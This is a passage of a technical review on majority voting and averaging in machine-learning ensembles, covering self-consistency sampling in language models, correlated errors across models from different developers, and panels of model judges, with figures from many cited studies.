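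The paper uses this to forecast the vote error. The joint error of N voters is the probability that two voters drawn at random, with replacement, are both wrong. The two draws pick the same voter with probability 1/N, and that voter is wrong at the mean error rate e. Otherwise they pick two different voters, who are both wrong with probability J′. Three networks and a set of labeled test examples are enough to estimate e and J′.

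The remaining step is to get from the joint error to the vote error. The paper defines the polarization of a group as the proportion of questions on which more than half the voters are wrong, divided by the joint error. It can be as high as 4 in general but is at most 2 in a competent group. For networks that fit their training data perfectly, the paper conjectures a maximum of 4/3. In tests with several network designs and data sets, all but one of these groups stayed below that value. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but using 4/3 as a typical value gives a simple forecast,

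vote error ≈ (4/3) × (e/N + (1 − 1/N) × J′).

For example, suppose each network is wrong on 6% of the images and any two are both wrong on 3%. The forecast is 4.8% for five networks, 4.4% for ten and 4.2% for twenty, and it never falls below 4%. The formula does not apply to a single network, where it gives 8% instead of 6%.

Forecasts based on three networks were close to the actual vote errors of groups of 8 to 20 networks in tests on photographs, clothing images and handwritten characters. In the same tests, the C-bound and the bound of Theisen and colleagues were well above the average network's error. The forecasts rely on a conjecture and on estimates from only three networks, so they are not guaranteed to hold.

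When N similar networks average their numerical predictions, they achieve, on average, exactly 1 − 1/N of the possible reduction in squared error. This factor also fits other measures. Kim and colleagues found that the part of their language models' loss that a larger ensemble could still remove fell roughly in proportion to 1/N. On 255 tabular data sets in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), four networks achieved about 85% of the gain that eight did, close to the 86% the factor predicts. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025) used groups of up to 64 networks to predict soil properties, and the gains levelled off after about 16, when only 6% of the possible gain is left according to the formula.

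## 2022 to 2026: Voting among samples from one language model

Every extra network in a deep ensemble needs another round of training. A language model can supply extra voters without more training, because it can answer the same question many times in different ways. The model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so each run can produce different text and reach a different answer.

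In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) took a vote among samples from one language model and called the method self-consistency. Their prompts contained a few worked examples, which led the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. They drew 40 samples for each question, ignored the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%, a gain of 17.9 points. On a set of science questions, the gain was 3.5 points.

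A single sample is often less accurate than greedy decoding, so comparing the vote with greedy decoding understates how much voting improves on a single sample. On a set of algebra questions, UL2, a smaller model, was right 23.6% of the time with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one sample and 25.3% with a vote among ten.

Voting even helped models that were usually wrong. It raised the accuracy of LaMDA, another Google model, from 17.1% to 27.7% on GSM8K. Condorcet's theorem assumes two possible answers, and in that case a vote among independent voters who are right 17% of the time should almost always be wrong. Arithmetic problems have many possible wrong answers, so the correct answer can win without a majority. Wang and colleagues suggested that correct lines of reasoning end in the same answer more often than incorrect ones do.

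### Independent on each question, correlated across questions

Samples for the same question are independent, because each run uses its own random draws and has no access to the others. Each sample therefore has the same probability p of answering that question correctly, whatever the other samples contain.

But p varies between questions, so the samples' errors are correlated across questions, like those of Eckhardt and Lee's programs. The difficulty function is 1 − p, and the error correlation ρ is again its variance divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p over the questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, sampled 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The correlation averaged 0.78, so an unlimited number of samples was worth at most about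 1.3 independent voters.

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the model's most probable answer wins the vote. With unlimited samples, the vote's accuracy equals the share of questions on which that answer is correct.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested whether this account is complete. They estimated the probability of each answer to each question from up to 90 samples and used these estimates to calculate how accurate votes of different sizes should be. They then measured the accuracy of actual votes of up to 30 samples, most of which they had drawn separately. Over 650 combinations of model, test and group size, the calculated and measured accuracies differed by 0.5 percentage points on average.

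### A model that is right 62% of the time

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 60% of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Its mean accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, and the error correlation between two samples is 0.5.

If the wrong answers to each question coincide, each hard question has one wrong answer with 80% of the votes. Voting over unlimited samples then gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, for an accuracy of 60%, which is lower than a single sample's. If the wrong answers scatter so that none reaches 20%, the right answer is the most common on every question, and voting over unlimited samples is 100% accurate.

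The table shows how the vote approaches these limits. The scattered case assumes that the wrong votes spread evenly over ten answers and that a random draw breaks ties. The last column is for independent voters who each have a 62% chance of being right on every two-option question.

| Samples | Wrong answers coincide | Wrong answers scatter | Independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
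| 3 | 62.5% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| 5 | 61.8% | 70.9% | 71.7% |
| 101 | 60.0% | over 96% | about 99% |
| Unlimited | 60% | 100% | 100% |

When the wrong answers coincide, accuracy rises slightly and then falls as samples are added. By Condorcet's formula for adding two voters, going from one sample to three gains 4.3 points on the easy questions and loses 3.8 on the hard ones. Going from three to five gains only 1.2 and loses 1.8. After three votes, there is little left to gain on the easy questions, but the model still gets some hard questions right by luck, and adding votes can turn those answers wrong.

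Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice tests, including one of high-school physics. They also derived the best number of samples for a mixture of easy and hard two-option questions. For the example above, their formula gives 2.4 samples, and the best odd number is three. In such mixtures, adding samples eventually lowers the vote's accuracy if the model's chance of answering correctly is closer to 50% on the hard questions than on the easy ones.

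### Majority and plurality

With more than two options, the winner needs only a plurality, or more votes than any other answer. On the hard questions in the scattered case, the vote is right even though 80% of the samples are wrong.

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) gives the example of a model with four answers to one question. The most likely answer, 111, comes up in 40% of samples, and the other three, 1, 2 and 702, come up in 25%, 20% and 15%. No answer has a majority, but 111 wins the plurality if there are enough samples. About 150 samples are needed for a 99% chance that 111 gets more votes than the answer 1. If the model had only two answers, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, about 30 samples would be enough. The number needed depends mainly on the gap between the two leading answers and grows roughly as one over the square of that gap, like the number of weak voters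 needed in Condorcet's theorem.

Correlation is a poor guide to the gain from voting when a question has many possible wrong answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič proved that, for questions with two options, unlimited voting changes accuracy by at most 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ). This is the rate at which two samples disagree, so it is the same upper limit that Theisen and colleagues derived for neural networks. In the example it equals 23.6 points, but voting gains 38 points when the wrong answers are scattered. The formula leaves out pairs of samples that give different wrong answers. With those pairs included, the samples disagree on about 47% of the questions, and the 38-point gain is below that limit.

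More varied samples do not necessarily make the vote more accurate, either. Fortuna and Bertalanič took 30 samples per question from one 7-billion-parameter model and raised the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 0.2 to 1.0. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the error correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.80, and the share of questions with at least one right sample rose from 33.3% to 47.5%, but the vote's accuracy fell from 30.8% to 29.3%. The extra right answers were too few to win the vote.

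### Where the curves flatten

Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples gave most of the gain from voting. Later measurements also show that the first few samples matter most, though accuracy can keep rising slowly as more are added. Komiyama and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. One sample was right 74.4% of the time, a vote of five 85.4%, and an unlimited vote, estimated from at least 80 samples per problem, 90.0%. Five samples gave about 70% of the possible gain. On all four of their tests, the model's accuracy still rose between 10 and 100 samples.

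A few samples are enough when one answer is far ahead, and more samples help only when the leading answers are close, so drawing the same number for every question is wasteful. Komiyama and colleagues' method stops sampling a question once the evidence for the leading answer is strong enough. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, an average of three samples per problem matched a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100.

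In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, accuracy rose little as more samples voted. Averaged over the 13 models, it was 34.3% on GSM8K for both one sample and a vote of 30, and on MATH-500 it went from 29.7% to 32.1%. Their prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, which makes the models less accurate and leaves the samples little chance to diverge before the answer. Two models reasoned first regardless of the prompt, and voting raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. For the other eleven, the change was between −1.0 and +1.0 points. The large gains of 2022 therefore probably depended heavily on the written reasoning, which lets samples reach their answers in different ways.

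### Smaller gains for stronger models

In 2022 the gains from voting grew with the size of the model. On GSM8K, voting added 3.2 points for UL2, which started at 4.1%, and 10.6 points for LaMDA. Voting helps a very weak model little because its most common answer is rarely right. It also has little to correct when a model makes few mistakes, as many newer models do on the older tests.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, took votes among 50 samples from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with about one eightieth of PaLM's parameters. The model already scored 87.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, and voting raised this to 89.4%. Voting helped more on harder tests, raising accuracy from 63.3% to 77.7% on MATH-500 and from 38.0% to 49.8% on a set of olympiad problems.

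Komiyama and colleagues tested eleven open models, mostly released in 2025, comparing a single sample with a vote among unlimited samples from the same model. The table shows six of them. The share of errors removed is the relative improvement that Theisen and colleagues used for neural networks.

| Model | AIME 2025, one sample | AIME 2025, unlimited vote | Errors removed on AIME | MATH-500, one sample | MATH-500, unlimited vote |
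|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datarus-R1-14B | 37.0% | 60.0% | 37% | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 60.0% | 73.3% | 33% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 83.3% | 53% | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.4% | 80.0% | 22% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 90.0% | 61% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.8% | 90.0% | 30% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

The gain from voting on the AIME shrinks from 23 points for the weakest model to 4 for the strongest. The share of errors removed shows no such trend, so stronger models gain less mostly because they have fewer errors to remove. With only 30 problems, though, each problem is worth 3.3 points. Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B have the same accuracy with one sample but differ by 10 points under unlimited voting, so their errors must be distributed differently. GPT-OSS-20B's errors fall more often on problems where its most common answer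 is still right, while Qwen3-14B's most common answer is more often wrong.

On easier tests, the gain from voting can be too small to justify the cost. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The smaller one, Flash-Lite, gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. That is one question out of the 250 tested. The larger one, Pro, went from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 samples, at about 15 times the cost. This removed four fifths of its errors, but only a handful of problems.

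Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about ten samples and declined slightly beyond 15. Loo thinks that extra samples add spurious errors to problems the model already solves. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because more votes make the right answer more likely to win wherever it is the model's most common answer. The decline could come from problems where the model's most common answer is wrong, from chance in a small sample, or from the method, since Loo had another model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

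### When the commonest answer is wrong

More samples cannot correct a wrong answer that the model prefers. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports evidence of this from tasks in which models had to plan a sequence of tool calls. When a wrong plan won the vote among samples from Qwen3.5-9B, the same plan won again in an independent run in 24 of 25 cases. In the 18 cases where a wrong plan won among samples from GPT-4o-mini, the most popular correct plan came within two votes of the winner only once.

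The right answer may also be missing from all the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 samples per question from three open reasoning models on 150 contest problems from 2025 and 2026. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. At least one of the 16 samples was right in 87.7% of cases, so a perfect judge choosing among them would have scored 9.3 percentage points higher. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the samples was right.

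Averaging numerical answers has a similar limit. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked ten models for rough estimates, such as how long a line all the people in Australia would make if they joined hands. Each model's samples clustered around a wrong value, and the error they shared made up 87% of the mean squared error, with errors measured in powers of ten. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity guarantees that the average's squared error is no larger than the samples' mean squared error, but here even an unlimited number of samples could remove only about 13% of it.

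Ma and Zhang also tried drawing eight more samples and replacing the winner if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When they required at least seven to agree, they never replaced an answer. They had more success when they had each model write eight programs to solve the problem and ran them. Replacing the winner whenever at least six programs agreed on another answer corrected 2.6 mistakes per 100 cases and introduced none. The programs came from the same models, but a model that favours a wrong answer in prose may not make the same mistake in code.

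## 2025 to 2026: Voting among different language models

Voting over more samples from one language model cannot correct a wrong answer that the model gives most often. A model from another company might give a different answer, so votes from several models could be closer to independent, as Condorcet assumed. Research since 2025 gives this idea limited support, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, and accurate models share more of them than weak ones. A vote among different models is usually more accurate than its average member but seldom more accurate than its best one.

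### How much two models' mistakes have in common

How often two models agree is a poor measure of how many mistakes they share, because accurate models often agree by both being right. If two models make independent errors, both are right on 81% of questions when each has 90% accuracy, but on only 25% when each has 50% accuracy.

A measure called error consistency removes this effect. It starts from the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, o, and compares it with the share that independent models with the same accuracies a₁ and a₂ would reach, c = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). The measure is

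(o − c) / (1 − c).

It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that are right and wrong on the same questions. If the models are equally accurate, it equals their error correlation.

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives, but that matters to a vote, since scattered wrong answers are easier to outvote. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It has the same form, but o is now the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. For questions with K options, the agreement expected by chance is

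c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(K − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. Using probabilities also avoids treating two models as opposites when one gives an option 49% and the other gives it 51%.

Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 four-option questions right, always with full confidence. They are both right on 87 and both wrong on 7, and they choose the same wrong option on 5 of those 7. Their error consistency is 0.67, because they are both right or both wrong on 94% of the questions and chance alone would give 82%. Their CAPA is 0.57, because they choose the same option on 92% and chance alone would give 81.3%.

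Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to leading models and found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. CAPA adjusts for accuracy, so this is not just the effect of models agreeing on right answers.

### Which models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure: how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

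When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Almost every pair agreed more often than random choice would predict. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

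Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract even models that had nothing else in common. The figures are therefore weaker evidence that the models work alike. The reason models choose the same wrong option doesn't affect a vote, because the option gets the same votes either way.

Kim and colleagues then tested which features of a pair of models are associated with shared mistakes. On the Hugging Face data, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they had the same basic architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. According to their fitted formula, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both err. If each is one standard deviation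 more accurate than average, this rises to about 74%.

These are associations, so they don't establish the cause. Models from one company probably share training data and methods, and some are modified copies of others. Two models from Meta, one of which adds image input to an earlier text model, agreed on 97% of their joint mistakes. Accurate models may make the same mistakes because the questions they still miss are mostly those with a very tempting wrong option. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because the models that answer such a question correctly all give the same answer and are all marked wrong.

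### Lower correlation without much less shared error

If models from one family are more alike, pairing models from different families should help. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured by how much. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true or false, and recorded how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

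p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This extends the earlier formula for two voters with the same error rate. The first term is the overlap expected if the models were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues compared the models' written verdicts with those of probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower across families, 8.9% instead of 9.8%. With another kind, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but the rate of shared errors was higher across families, 8.9% instead of 8.4%.

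The formula shows how this can happen. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. If the less similar partner also accepts 25% of false claims, the shared rate rises to 9.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found that the shared-error rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a change of about one point from mixing families is small compared with the other differences between pairs.

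They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the data. It cannot catch the shared error when two models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because each model's answers are consistent.

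### Votes compared with the average model and the best model

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The average model was right 74.6% of the time, the majority vote 84.3% and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90.5%. The vote removed 38% of the average model's errors, but four models beat it. Fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

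At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, all but five. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted a correct minority.

Some of the hardest questions show where the shared errors came from. Two depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. On others, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", but the models chose a more specific option. Most of the voters lacked the same information or chose the same wrong option, so adding voters could not help much.

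Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for a user who knows which model is best. A track record would probably have identified the best model here, since Gemini's lead over every other model was statistically significant. For a user who would otherwise pick a model at random, voting adds almost ten points. The researchers also found that models group by accuracy more than by developer, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. But they measured similarity by how often two models chose the same option, so part of this pattern comes from accurate models agreeing on the correct option.

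In the medical test in *From Small to Large*, a vote among all twelve models scored 0.3 points below the best single model and cost 10.2 times as much. The best committee of four scored 89.4%, 1.1 points above the best model, at 3.1 times the cost. But that committee was picked from all possible committees of four by its score on the same questions, so its result overstates what a committee chosen in advance would gain.

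*BioEVAL* (2026) reports a similar search on 359 bioengineering questions. The best group of five scored 92.5%, compared with 90.0% for the best single model, a gain of about nine questions. One of the five was Qwen-3.5-0.8B, a tiny model whose mistakes differed from those of the larger ones. The group was again chosen and scored on the same questions.

A fair comparison should also include a vote among several samples from the best model alone. Ma and Zhang found that combining GPT-OSS-20B with Qwen3-30B gave no clear improvement over a vote among eight samples from Qwen3-30B, which requires running only one model. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's question-answering tests, mixed groups clearly beat their average member but not their strongest.

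Averaging numerical answers worked better than voting. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged rough estimates from five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average beat the individual models. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) reports a similar gain in predicting what readers pay attention to in a document, with the average of four weaker models beating the best model. Opposite errors cancel in an average, but voting cannot combine two wrong options into a right one.

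### Choosing which models vote

Turkmen and colleagues proved that choosing the most accurate models is the best way to form a group if the models err independently. When their errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model may contribute more than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes as the models already chosen.

Their method starts with the most accurate model and adds one at a time, choosing the candidate that tells the most about the right answer beyond what the chosen models already tell. It measures this by mutual information, I, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model's chance of erring does not depend on what the right answer is, a candidate's contribution equals

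I(right answer; its vote) − I(its vote; the group's votes) + I(its errors; the group's errors).

The formula rewards accuracy and penalises repetition of the group's votes. The last term is less intuitive because it rewards a relationship between errors. Shapley and Grofman's example of three voters illustrates why the formula needs this term, since the relationship between the voters' errors shows when a unanimous verdict is wrong.

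Turkmen and colleagues tested the method on 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions, using groups chosen from twelve models. For each pattern of votes in a group, they picked the answer that had more often been right with that pattern on 80% of the statements, rather than taking a simple majority. They measured the error on the other 20%.

The five models chosen by their method had an error of 16.3% as a group, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The most accurate single model, GPT-5-chat, had an error of 16.9% in the run for which they list accuracies. The five most accurate models together therefore did about as well as GPT-5-chat alone, and the group chosen by their method did a little over half a percentage point better.

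The accuracy ranking picked four OpenAI models in a row. In the common-factor model, the hidden scores of models from the same family had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 across families. The new method picked two OpenAI models and then one each from Qwen, Moonshot and Google. A version that only rewarded accuracy and penalised repetition added much weaker models early, and its error stayed at about 17.3%.

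On 10,000 statements made from a general-knowledge test, the method had an error rate of 14.1% with six models, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models and 15.0% for the best single model in one run. With all 13 models, the error rate rose to 17.1%. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns of votes, but only 8,000 statements were available for learning what each pattern means.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose groups of models without using test questions. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Texts written in similar ways share patterns, so they compress better as a pair. To isolate this effect, they removed the part of the result predicted by the answers' length and mix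 of characters.

One study scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models for diversity and kept the 200 most diverse. It compared these with groups of equally capable models, using half of each test's questions to match the groups and the other half to score them. If fewer than three members gave the same answer, the group gave no answer. Over ten benchmarks, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the matched groups, and the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on every benchmark.

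| Correct answers per 100 questions | Groups chosen for diversity | Equally capable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote, at least three of five | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Plurality vote | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Best member, chosen on the other half of the questions | 84.7 | 84.4 |

Both kinds of vote beat the average member by a wide margin, but neither came close to the best member. The gain from diversity itself was about one question in a hundred, and it came partly from leaving more questions unanswered. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the ten tests, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but 1.2 fewer right ones, because they more often failed to reach a majority.

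Differences in the meaning of the models' answers were a poorer guide to shared mistakes. After Tieman and Markou held their own measure fixed, models whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer mistakes. They suspect the gain is small because there is little diversity to exploit, even among models from 20 providers.

### Questions that every model misses

No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed if all the answers are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, turned this into a test that a user can run before building a combined system. Let β be the share of questions that every model misses. A majority vote, or a program that sends each question to one of the models, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. The largest possible gain over the best model is therefore that model's error rate minus β.

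Chen measured β on three kinds of test, using up to 67 models from 21 providers.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best model | Missed by every model | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open-ended mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Contest programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice science | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |

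The GPQA Diamond result depends heavily on the test's multiple-choice format. When 52 models choose from a few options, at least one is almost sure to be right, if only by luck, but voting cannot identify which one. When Chen asked some of the same questions without the options, all the models missed the same 10 of 79 (12.7%). The Colombian test is a weak guide to voting for the same reason, since its ceiling of 98.4% was 14 points above the vote's accuracy.

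The error correlation between pairs of models does not determine β, as the earlier three-voter examples showed. Chen fitted the common-factor model to the mathematics results, and it predicted that all the models would miss the same 2.1% of the questions, less than half the measured share. Using a separate correlation for each pair raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

There was no gap for two models, but it grew steadily as the group got larger. In the common-factor model, the probability that every voter is wrong falls towards zero as voters join. If all the language models fail on some questions, that probability stops falling. Turkmen and colleagues found that a version of the common-factor model closely matched the joint errors of their twelve language models. The two results may be compatible, since the gap is small in small groups. The estimate of 5.2% is based on only 17 questions,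 and the data are consistent with values from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Chen also tested voting within all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points lower than the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points lower on a mixture of easier tests. The two weaker models often outvoted the strongest.

Groups of roughly equal models did better. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared groups of three different models with three samples from the best single model. The mixed groups gained 2.7 points on average. Their members' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for samples from the one model. On the mathematics questions, where the different models were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

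### Panels of model judges

Developers often use language models to judge the answers of other models, and some take a vote among several judges. Shared mistakes are especially harmful here, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

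Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher ratings, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy.

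A panel of judges from several companies should dilute such favouritism. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In three of the four data sets, the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models had to pick the better of two answers.

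| Data set | Vote of nine judges | Best judge | Prediction for independent judges | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time and the panel 72.0%, which is 4.5 points better than its average member but only 0.2 better than its best. A majority of three independent voters with the average judge's accuracy would be right 75.2% of the time. The panel's accuracy lies between that of one such voter and three, as its effective number of 2.18 independent judges suggests. With an average error correlation of 0.39, adding more similar judges could not raise the effective number above about 2.6.

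Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from two companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the better judges made errors on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. In votes among samples of one model, by contrast, written reasoning seems to account for much of the gain.

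Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of unclear sentences, since the human annotators often disagreed too. But even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy did not fix the problem, raising the MNLI score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dropping a judge sometimes helped more, and the panel gained 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SLMJury* (2026) reports results for all ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges in another test. The best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

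A unanimous panel is also less reliable than it looks. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had made errors independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%.
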